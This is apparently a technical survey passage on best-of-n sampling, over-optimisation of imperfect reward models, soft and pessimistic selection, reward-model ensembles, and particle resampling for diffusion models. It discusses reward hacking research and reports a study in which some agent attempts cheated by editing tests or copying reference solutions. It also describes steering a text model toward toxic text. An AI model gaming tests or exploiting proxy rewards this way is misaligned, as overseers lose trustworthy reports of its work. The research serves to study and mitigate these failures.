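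The crowding measure and the Vendi score both used the same image network, so some of the gain may be specific to that network. The rewritten prompts also became more varied when measured with a different network, which suggests that the gain isn't only an artefact. The width h also needs tuning. The Vendi score was 10 at h = 10, nearly 20 at h = 25, and 12 at h = 30. The method turns back into ordinary GRPO if h is too small, because no image seems to have neighbours, or if h is too large, because all images seem equally crowded.

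## Choosing the best of n answers with an imperfect reward model

Best-of-n draws n independent answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It doesn't change the model, and for each n it samples exactly from its target distribution. Training, by contrast, can stop short of its target or overshoot it, which makes it hard to tell how much of a bad result comes from the reward. If best-of-n answers get worse as n grows, the reward must be the cause.

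### The distribution that best-of-n produces

An answer's quantile u is the share of the base model's answers that score below it. For a single base sample, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n samples has a quantile below u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the best sample's quantile is therefore n·u^(n−1), which is the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the base probability of each answer. This factor equals n·exp((n−1)·log u), so best-of-n is a reward-tilted distribution with log u as the reward and n − 1 as the tilt strength. It depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, and it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before.

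The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers. The average of log u among them is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4, 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the base model at any practical n. If several answers share a score, the formula is only an upper bound, a result that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) credits to Beirami and colleagues. The same paper notes that best-of-n can return only what the base model produces, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the base model writes one. If one answer in a million gets a mistakenly high reward, a best-of-100 sampler will draw such an answer about once in 10,000 prompts.

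### Why the winning score is too high

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the highest of many scores usually reflects both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

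The simplest model of this has a proxy reward s = v + e, where the true reward v and the error e are independent and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. Let k be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward:

k = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²).

We can write the true reward as v = k·s + w, where s is the proxy reward and w is the remainder. The covariance of w and s is σ_v² − k·(σ_v² + σ_e²), which is zero. Since w and s are jointly normal, this means they are independent. Choosing an answer by its s therefore leaves the average of w at zero, so the winner's average true reward is k times its average proxy reward.

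If the true reward and the error both have variance 1, then k = ½ and the averages are:

| n | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward | True reward with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the winning score is error at every n. As n grows, the answers improve less than the score rises, and less than they would with a perfect selector, but they never get worse. More noise lowers k without changing this pattern. Ordinary, evenly spread noise therefore explains smaller gains than expected but does not explain a decline, which must have some other cause.

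Exact tilting of the same model with strength λ raises the mean true reward by λ·σ_v² and produces a KL divergence of λ²·(σ_v² + σ_e²)/2 nats from the untilted model. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

### What makes the true reward fall

One possible cause is an error that is usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose the proxy is exact for 999 answers in 1,000, but a glitch adds a huge random amount, unrelated to quality, to the score of the other one. If any of the n samples has a glitch, an answer with a glitch is selected, and its true reward is on average no better than that of a random answer. If the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the selected answer's average true reward is 1.52 at n = 10, 2.27 at n = 100, 1.19 at n = 1,000 and nearly zero at n = 5,000.

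Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, an extreme score therefore almost always comes from an extreme error. As the required score rises, the average true reward of the answers that reach it returns to the base model's average. If the error has a very light tail and the true reward has no upper limit, that average instead grows without bound. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the same question, gives the practical rule that one can optimise fully when the error is independent and light-tailed, but should limit optimisation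 when it is heavy-tailed.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A KL penalty also fails when the proxy reward has heavy tails. Suppose training raises the share of answers that score above some high level t to c/t. This adds about c to the average reward, while the KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero as t rises. So in principle a model can get an enormous proxy reward while staying almost identical to the base model. Here the normalising total Z of the tilted distribution is infinite, so no exact tilt exists.

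Kwa and colleagues then examined real reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. The evidence was less clear for 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also searched for strings that would get undeservedly high scores, but the highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. From this they infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too.

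However, the reassuring theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that this condition seems not to hold in practice. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found what can happen without it. They considered tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, and assumed normal scores for each group, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. The best of many normal samples lies about √(2·log n) standard deviations above its mean. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, selection helps at first. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best correct one at roughly

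n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7 when the means differ by 1 and about 3,000 when they differ by 2. As n grows past n*, accuracy falls towards zero, even though neither score distribution has a heavy tail. Scores that look normally distributed, like those from Starling, therefore don't rule out a decline in accuracy.

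Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, each with 10,000 answers, which they scored with six leading reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score, and wrong answers often had the larger variance. In some settings accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. They also built a stopping rule from the formula. It fits two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers, and stops sampling near the estimated n*. On the datasets where best-of-n accuracy declined, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples, but it did not raise accuracy elsewhere. They did not measure how varied the selected answers were.

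Selection doesn't always lead to exploits. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a model to choose among candidate actions at each step of a task, and had a judge inspect all 2,300 attempts that passed the final check. The judge labelled 17 as cheating, for example by editing the tests or copying the reference solution. There were at most three such cases in any setting, and no significant increase under selection. This is good evidence that the higher pass rates were genuine. It has less bearing on the decline Yano and colleagues describe, in which the selected answer is simply wrong, because the judge did not inspect failed attempts.

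### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward of a great many answers, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a method that most later experiments copy. They replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

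For best-of-n, one formula fitted the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the base model's average score set to zero, it is

gold score = d·(a − b·d).

The slope of this curve is a − 2b·d, so the score peaks at d = a/2b, with a value of a²/4b. It then returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the d and four times the KL of the peak. For a reward model whose gold score peaks at 4 nats, or about n = 150, the formula predicts a return to the base model's level at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. A moderate overshoot loses little of the peak gain, since 83% of it remains at twice the optimal KL.

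Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new scores well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

The term a·d has the same shape as the gain in the Gaussian model, where true reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues link a to ordinary noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute most of the b term to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent noise can't explain the whole fitted curve, which eventually drops below the base model's average gold score. Under such noise, a better answer always has a better chance of being chosen,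 so the average can't fall below that level.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, and b changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak score. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter language model started from better answers and gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score still peaked at almost the same KL.

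For reinforcement learning, the fitted law was d·(a − b·log d), with different constants, which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. The two methods were much closer when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score at its peak.

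Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in training. At a given KL, runs with a penalty earned a higher proxy score than unpenalised runs but the same gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Replies in a forum discussion of the paper, where Gao posted as leogao, also show less confidence in this result than in the paper's other findings.

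The gold score doesn't measure whether the answers also became more alike. When a reader of the forum post asked how much training reduces the entropy of the outputs, the team had no data to hand, but said that in their general experience entropy falls roughly linearly during training. The experiment also leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

### The four modes under best-of-n

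In the example with modes A to D, the proxy ranks D highest, then C, B and A. Best-of-n returns D whenever at least one of the n samples is a D, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It returns C if there is a C but no D, and so on down the ranking.

| n | A | B | C | D | Effective modes | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
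| 4 | 3% | 21% | 42% | 34% | 3.2 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| 16 | <0.1% | 0.3% | 18% | 81% | 1.6 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| 64 | ≈0% | ≈0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Four samples usually contain no D, which gives C, the best mode by true reward, a good chance of being chosen. Sixteen samples contain at least one D 81% of the time. The proxy reward rises throughout, but the true reward peaks at n = 4 and is below its n = 1 value by n = 16. Diversity is already falling between n = 1 and n = 4, while the true reward is still improving.

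The KL divergence stays below the formula's values (1.84 nats at n = 16 and 3.17 nats at n = 64) because all outputs in a mode have the same score. It can't exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, for any n, because D makes up a tenth of the base model's output.

An exact tilt with λ = 2.85 has the same KL divergence as best-of-4. Its mean proxy reward is higher (1.64 compared with 1.59), because the exact tilt maximises mean proxy reward for a given KL. But its mean true reward is lower (1.15 compared with 1.25), because the tilt depends on how far D's score is above C's, which the proxy gets wrong, while best-of-n uses only the ranking. A method that optimises the proxy more efficiently can therefore get a lower true reward, though with other proxy errors the tilt could have a higher true reward than best-of-n.

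### Softer selection

In ordinary best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of optimisation. Soft best-of-n adds a separate parameter, λ, to control the strength. It draws n answers and picks one at random, choosing answer i with probability proportional to exp(λ·r_i), where r_i is the answer's reward. At λ = 0 it returns an ordinary base sample, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. For a fixed λ, drawing more samples brings the result closer to the reward-tilted distribution of that strength, so optimisation does not keep getting stronger as computation increases.

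Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing λ with HedgeTune, which needs a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and solves for the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which the true reward and the proxy quantile have zero covariance among the selected answers, in line with the covariance rule for exact tilting. The true rewards can come from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run every time.

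HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score lies between the 30th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 60% of the time at n = 1, 72% at n = 2, 1% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 50,000, so the average reverses twice. The theorem needs a further condition, for instance that the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This may often be approximately true, but where it isn't, a search for a turning point can find the wrong one. The theorem's heading suggests that a decline is inevitable, but the theorem also allows steady improvement.

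Khalaf and colleagues ran their more realistic test on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model, and they trained small proxies on preferences of which up to a quarter were deliberately wrong. Where the true reward fell under best-of-n, soft selection with a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy altogether. In an artificial test in which the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, tuned soft selection scored about 10% higher than best-of-n from around n = 50. Softer selection should also choose less common answers more often, but the experiments did not measure diversity.

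Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-n with a random n, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, it matches the average reward of an exact tilt, and its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 nats higher. It therefore approximates the exact tilt with little compute, but it keeps any errors in the proxy.

### Pessimism and ensembles

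Soft selection treats all high scores alike, whereas a pessimistic method tries to discount those most likely to be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why this might be necessary. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on samples from the base model. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n, so the average error on the selected answers is at most √n·ε. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the loss grows with n at about the same rate as this bound.

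For example, a reward model may be exact except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a score 1 point too high. The model's ε is only 0.01, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test. If the worthless answer has the highest score, best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time, and the average error on selected answers is 0.63.

Huang and colleagues replace the KL charge with a χ² (chi-squared) charge, which grows much faster when a rare answer becomes common. It equals half the average of (q/p − 1)² over base samples. The distribution that maximises the average reward minus β times this charge is

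q(x) = p(x)·max( 0, (r(x) − c)/β ),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability now grows in proportion to its score above c, instead of exponentially. For the four modes with β = 0.1, c is 1.33, and D gets 67% and C gets 33%. The exponential tilt gives D 99% at the same β, although the two charges have different units and so the comparison is only rough. The mean true reward is 1.17, slightly above the base model's. But A and B vanish completely, because their scores are below c. Pessimism of this kind protects against overrated answers without necessarily preserving variety.

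The pessimistic algorithm draws N answers, estimates c from their scores and picks one by rejection sampling. For a fixed β, Huang and colleagues prove a lower limit on its performance that holds however large N becomes. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sampling up to 8,192 answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With OASST, the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer, while the pessimistic algorithm was 0.9% more accurate.

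With the two largest reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by about 12% and 13%, and pessimism did no better. On two other benchmarks, many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β for pessimism but an untuned n for best-of-n. Pessimism is therefore mainly useful as protection against a weak reward model. The paper reports accuracy but no measure of diversity.

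Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the χ² method too conservative because it discourages unusual answers even when the reward model scores them correctly. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of individual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of answer. Caution subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's reward, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score, as usual.

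They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

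On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. On the other two benchmarks, which are harder and include kinds of questions the small network was not trained on, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked best. Even on GSM8K, familiarity alone did nearly as well as familiarity combined with the reward. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing typical answers, and less from correcting the reward. This may be partly because typical answers are more likely to follow format instructions. In one example, the reward model gave its top score to a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format, while caution selected a short, correct one that followed it.

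A preference for typical answers is reasonable for arithmetic, where one correct solution is enough. In creative work, it could remove the unusual outputs that people want. Yu and colleagues measured only accuracy, and higher accuracy on arithmetic is not evidence that caution would keep outputs varied.

Another way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They repeated the gold-model experiment up to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, and in one version flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people.

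With the flipped labels, selecting by the mean score still led to over-optimisation, because one very high score can pull the mean up. Selecting by the lowest score or with the disagreement penalty led to no decline at any n tested. By the end, the ensembles had raised the gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. These gains added to those from larger reward models and more data. On the forum, leogao had guessed that ten small reward models, trained in the ordinary way on different splits or shufflings of the data, would do much worse than a single model ten times the size. Coste and colleagues compared ensembles with single models of the same size as their members, so their result doesn't settle that question.

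Ensembles help only where their members make different mistakes. Models that start from the same pre-trained network and learn from the same comparisons may all overrate the same long or flattering answer, in which case even the lowest score is too high. Yu and colleagues cite Eisenstein and others (2023), who found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score and how often the stand-in for human judges preferred the new answers, neither of which measures diversity.

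### Soft selection in robot control

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection outside language in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The robot carried out the winning sequence before choosing again. Selecting at every step in this way is related to the resampling methods that image generators use.

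Khattar and colleagues made the simulator wrong in controlled ways, either by adding errors of around 10 centimetres to its predicted object positions or by making its simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They then ran 60 tasks ten times each in a separate simulation that stood in for the real world, and counted how often the robot finished a task without breaking a safety rule.

Selection with a faulty simulator still helped on average. Going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. The losses occurred only in particular tasks. In one group of tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. A separate analysis of position errors in 40 of the tasks showed how this can happen. The top-scoring candidate among those the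 simulator predicted to be safe was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. A filter that relies on the same predictions can't catch these cases.

With the number of candidates fixed at 75, soft selection had these effects at its better settings:

| Simulator error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
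| Arm responds too weakly (λ = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly (λ = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions (λ = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Khattar and colleagues divided the scores by their typical spread before applying λ. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so the completion rates have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The researchers also picked these settings out of four after seeing the results, so even the larger gains are uncertain. No single λ was best on both measures for every type of error, and the researchers call the improvement modest.

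Two of the soft results exceed the 49.8% that hard selection reached with an accurate simulator, so correcting for simulator error can't be the whole explanation. Even the accurate simulator predicted only five control steps ahead, so its score was a proxy for finishing the task. Some randomness may keep the robot from following that score too closely. The experiment measured completion and safety violations but not how varied the robot's movements were.

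## Resampling unfinished images: how a few samples take all the weight

Soft best-of-n gives each finished answer a weight of exp(λ·r) and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The same method works for images, but a diffusion model needs dozens of steps to make each picture, and most of the finished pictures are discarded. Image samplers therefore often compare partly denoised pictures, drop the unpromising ones and copy the rest. With either method, the results are varied only if many pictures share the weight, but at the tilt strengths in common use, one or two can have nearly all of it.

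### One weighted batch

Suppose the base model produces n finished images. To represent the tilted distribution, we must weight each image x in proportion to its importance weight, p_λ(x)/p(x) = exp(λ·r(x))/Z. Z is unknown but the same for every image, so we can compute w = exp(λ·r(x)) for each one and divide by the batch total. Drawing images in proportion to these weights is soft best-of-n again, which matches the tilted distribution only in the limit of a large batch, as Mattar and Freedman (2026) explain in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*.

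In a finite batch the weights can be very uneven. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) of n images is n when their weights are equal and 1 when one image has all the weight. A batch with an ESS near 1 suffers from weight degeneracy. Four images with weights 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an ESS of (7 + 1 + 1 + 1)² / (7² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 100/52, or about 1.9.

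For a large batch, ESS/n approaches E[w]²/E[w²], where both averages are over the base model. Suppose the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(λ·r) is then exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), and putting 2λ in place of λ gives the average squared weight, exp(2λμ + 2λ²σ²). The effective fraction of the batch is therefore

exp(2λμ + λ²σ²) / exp(2λμ + 2λ²σ²) = exp(−λ²σ²).

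The KL divergence from the base is λ²σ²/2, as in the Gaussian model of reward errors, because it equals λ(μ + λσ²) − log Z, where μ + λσ² is the tilted mean reward. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*. If two rewards are jointly normal, the divergence between their tilts is half the variance of their difference, after each reward is multiplied by λ. A predictor that takes little compute and explains 80% of a reward's variance therefore leaves 20% of the original divergence, which still grows with λ².

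| λσ | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Images needed per effective image, exp(λ²σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 8 | 3,000 | 8.9 million |

At λσ = 2, the formula gives an ESS of about 1.2 for a batch of 64 images. The ESS computed from an actual batch will usually be higher, at around 7, with roughly 30% of the weight on a single image. The two differ because the formula averages over very rare images with enormous weights, and a typical batch contains none of them. The ESS computed from a batch can therefore overstate how well the batch represents the reward-tilted distribution.

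### How many samples a strong tilt needs

The last two columns of the table give very different estimates of the sample size needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the first, exp(KL), is about right. The KL divergence is the average, over images from the target, of the logarithm of the normalised weight p_λ(x)/p(x). Let s be the typical size of this logarithm's fluctuations around its average. Then exp(KL) samples multiplied by the exponential of several s are enough, and exp(KL) divided by the same factor is too few. Their theorems cover both known and unknown Z.

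Suppose the base model is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the reward is the number of heads. A tilt of λ = 0.85 produces the distribution of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which implies a sample size of about 3,700, whereas a calculation from the variance gives 2.8 million. The smaller figure is only a rough guide, because the log weights have a standard deviation of about 3.9 under the tilted distribution, and a shift of one standard deviation in either direction changes the sample size by a factor of 50.

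The earlier example of normal rewards with λσ = 2 shows where the difference comes from. The tilted distribution is a bell curve centred two standard deviations above the base mean. About one base image in 44 scores at least that high, so a batch of 64 contains one or two on average. But most of the average squared weight comes from images around four standard deviations above the mean, and only one base image in 30,000 scores that high. Such images make up about 2% of the tilted distribution, so a batch without them can still describe most of the target, but the small chance of drawing one makes the variance huge.

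The figure to use depends on the purpose. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives a sufficient and a necessary sample size from the ratio E[w²]/E[w]², the inverse of the effective fraction. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, finds that this ratio gives the sharper requirement when the average squared weight is finite, but for a narrower class of properties to estimate. When that average is infinite, he recommends a different effective sample size, the exponential of the entropy of the weights. This is the same formula as the effective number of modes, applied to images in a batch. For normal rewards it approaches n·exp(−KL), so 64 images at λσ = 2 have an effective sample size of about 8.7.

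His argument also implies that the weights on n images, however uneven, are never more than log n nats from equal weights. A batch of 64 therefore can't adequately represent a target more than about 4.2 nats from the base model, and for a batch of four the limit is 1.4 nats.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replaced the rough threshold with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. For the total weight to be reliable, n must be large compared with p_λ(x)/p(x) for nearly every x drawn from the target. Their theorem is about sequences of increasingly hard problems, but it also suggests how large n should be for a single problem. At λσ = 2, half of the target's images have a ratio above 7.4 and one in twenty has a ratio above 200, so a careful user would want well over 200 images.

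The effective fraction falls less in the four-mode example than with normal rewards, because the top mode, D, isn't rare. It is 88% at λ = 1, 15% at λ = 5 and 10% at λ = 10, where the formula for normal rewards would give less than 0.01%. Every image from D has the same weight, so once D has nearly all the probability, the effective fraction levels off at D's share of the base model, which is 10%. A batch of 64 is then equivalent to 6.4 images, all from D. The ESS is still reasonably high, but there is almost no diversity because the target itself has only one mode left.

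A batch can also have a high ESS and still miss a mode. Suppose D appeared once in a million images but had half of the target's probability, and all other images had equal weights. A batch of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no D, so its ESS would be 1,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest share of the total weight held by any one image over repeated batches, and accepting a batch size once this average falls below a threshold such as 1%. They also give nearly the same counterexample to this test. No test that uses only the weights in the batch can detect a kind of image that the batch doesn't contain.

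### Steering pictures before they are finished

Weighting finished images wastes computation on pictures that end up with no weight. Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods from statistics, spreads the selection over the whole process. It moves a population of samples forward together and resamples them along the way. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues applied it to reward-tilting in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*. They call their version Feynman–Kac steering, after a formula that relates weighted random paths to differential equations. It works as follows:

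1. Start k images from independent random noise. Each one is a particle.
2. Let the base model remove some of the noise from each particle.
3. Use the model to predict the clean picture that each particle is heading towards, and score this prediction with the reward function.
4. Turn the scores into positive numbers called potentials, which serve as the weights.
5. Draw k particles in proportion to their potentials, with replacement. A particle with a high potential may get several copies, and one with a low potential will probably disappear.
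6. Return to step 2, and continue until the pictures are finished.

Copies end up different only because each receives its own random noise after the split. Some generators, such as those trained by flow matching, add no randomness after the starting noise, so copies would stay identical. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (Mark, Galustian and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding noise during generation and correcting the model's movements so that the unsteered distribution stays the same.

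Different potentials can be used, but their product along each particle's path from noise to finished image x must equal exp(λ·r(x)). Each resampling multiplies a path's expected number of copies by its potential, apart from a factor common to all particles. The path's final probability is therefore proportional to its base probability times the product of its potentials. Because that product equals exp(λ·r(x)), the finished images follow the tilted distribution, even if the intermediate scores were poor. This guarantee applies only as k goes to infinity. With few particles, poor scores can eliminate a picture, and no later step can bring it back.

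Singhal and colleagues tested three kinds of potential:

- The difference potential is exp(λ·(new score − previous score)). If a particle's scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the starting score counts as zero, the changes add up to 0.9, the final reward.
- The max potential uses the particle's highest score so far, exp(λ·highest score).
- The sum potential uses the total of all its scores so far.

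The max and sum potentials count the same score repeatedly, so the last potential divides out the excess. Suppose one particle scores 0.2 higher than another at every step, with λ = 10 and four resamplings before the end. Under the tilt, the total weight ratio should be e², or 7.4 to 1. The difference potential applies this ratio once, at the first resampling. The max potential applies it four times, for a combined ratio of about 3,000 to 1, and the last step then undoes most of this. By then, resampling has probably eliminated the lower-scoring particle.

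The max potential nevertheless gave the best scores on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts. With four particles and Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, the average particle scored 61.6 with the max potential, 57.8 with the difference potential and 56.9 with the sum potential. With eight particles, the lead of max over difference shrank for all four generators tested, as one would expect if all potentials approach the same target as the number of particles grows. The max potential selects more strongly than the tilt requires, so its higher scores with four particles do not necessarily mean that it samples the tilted distribution better. Singhal and colleagues also found that it produced less varied images. Mark and colleagues warn that these potentials favour high-reward regions and may not reproduce the whole target, and they advise against eliminating low-reward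 regions early.

### Why early scores mislead

Correct steering would use each unfinished picture's soft value, divided here by λ to put it on the same scale as the reward. The reward of the predicted clean picture is a substitute that takes less compute. Early in generation, however, a diffusion model's prediction is an average of many possible pictures, and the reward of that average can differ widely from the rewards of the pictures themselves.

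Expected reward is the wrong weight for an unfinished picture, even when it is estimated perfectly. Suppose two unfinished pictures are equally common. The first has an even chance of ending with a reward of 0 or 2, and the second is certain to end with 1.2. The second has the higher expected reward. At λ = 10, however, the first has a soft value of 1.93, and the tilted distribution gives its possible final images about 1,500 times as much total probability as those of the second.

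One remedy is to give early scores less weight. Mark and colleagues often multiply each score by a factor that grows during generation, particularly with the sum potential. With four resamplings, their formula gives factors of 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.48. Another remedy is to predict the final reward more accurately. Singhal and colleagues steered an image model towards one of 1,000 object classes, using four particles and the reward's gradient. When they scored predicted clean images, a classifier gave the correct class an average probability of 0.59 with the difference potential and 0.65 with the max potential. When they scored with a classifier trained on noisy images, the average was 0.88 with either potential. In this test, improving the scores raised the average much more than changing the potential did.

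Better predictions also optimise the proxy harder. To look for dangerous behaviour in language models, the same researchers steered MDLM, a text diffusion model, towards toxic text. They estimated the reward of an unfinished text by completing it several times, and measured the results with the classifier used for steering and with a second, held-out classifier:

| Sampler | Toxic by steering classifier | Toxic by held-out classifier |
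|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 4 particles, 4 completions | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| 4 particles, 16 completions | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| 8 particles, 4 completions | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| 8 particles, 16 completions | 64.7% | 51.7% |

At first, the held-out classifier labels more text as toxic than the steering classifier. In the last two rows it labels less, and the final gain is 11.3 points on the steering classifier but only 3.4 on the held-out one. The held-out rate never falls, so over-optimisation hasn't started, but a growing part of the gain seems specific to the steering classifier.

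### What four particles gained, and what they lost

For their main image experiment, Singhal and colleagues used ImageReward, a model of human preferences with scores between −2 and 2. They steered with four particles, the max potential and λ = 10. Generation took 100 steps, and resampling took place with 80, 60, 40 and 20 steps left, and at the end. They then kept the image with the highest reward. These are the GenEval scores:

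| Generator | One image | Best of 4 independent images | Best of 4 steered particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 54.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.8 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
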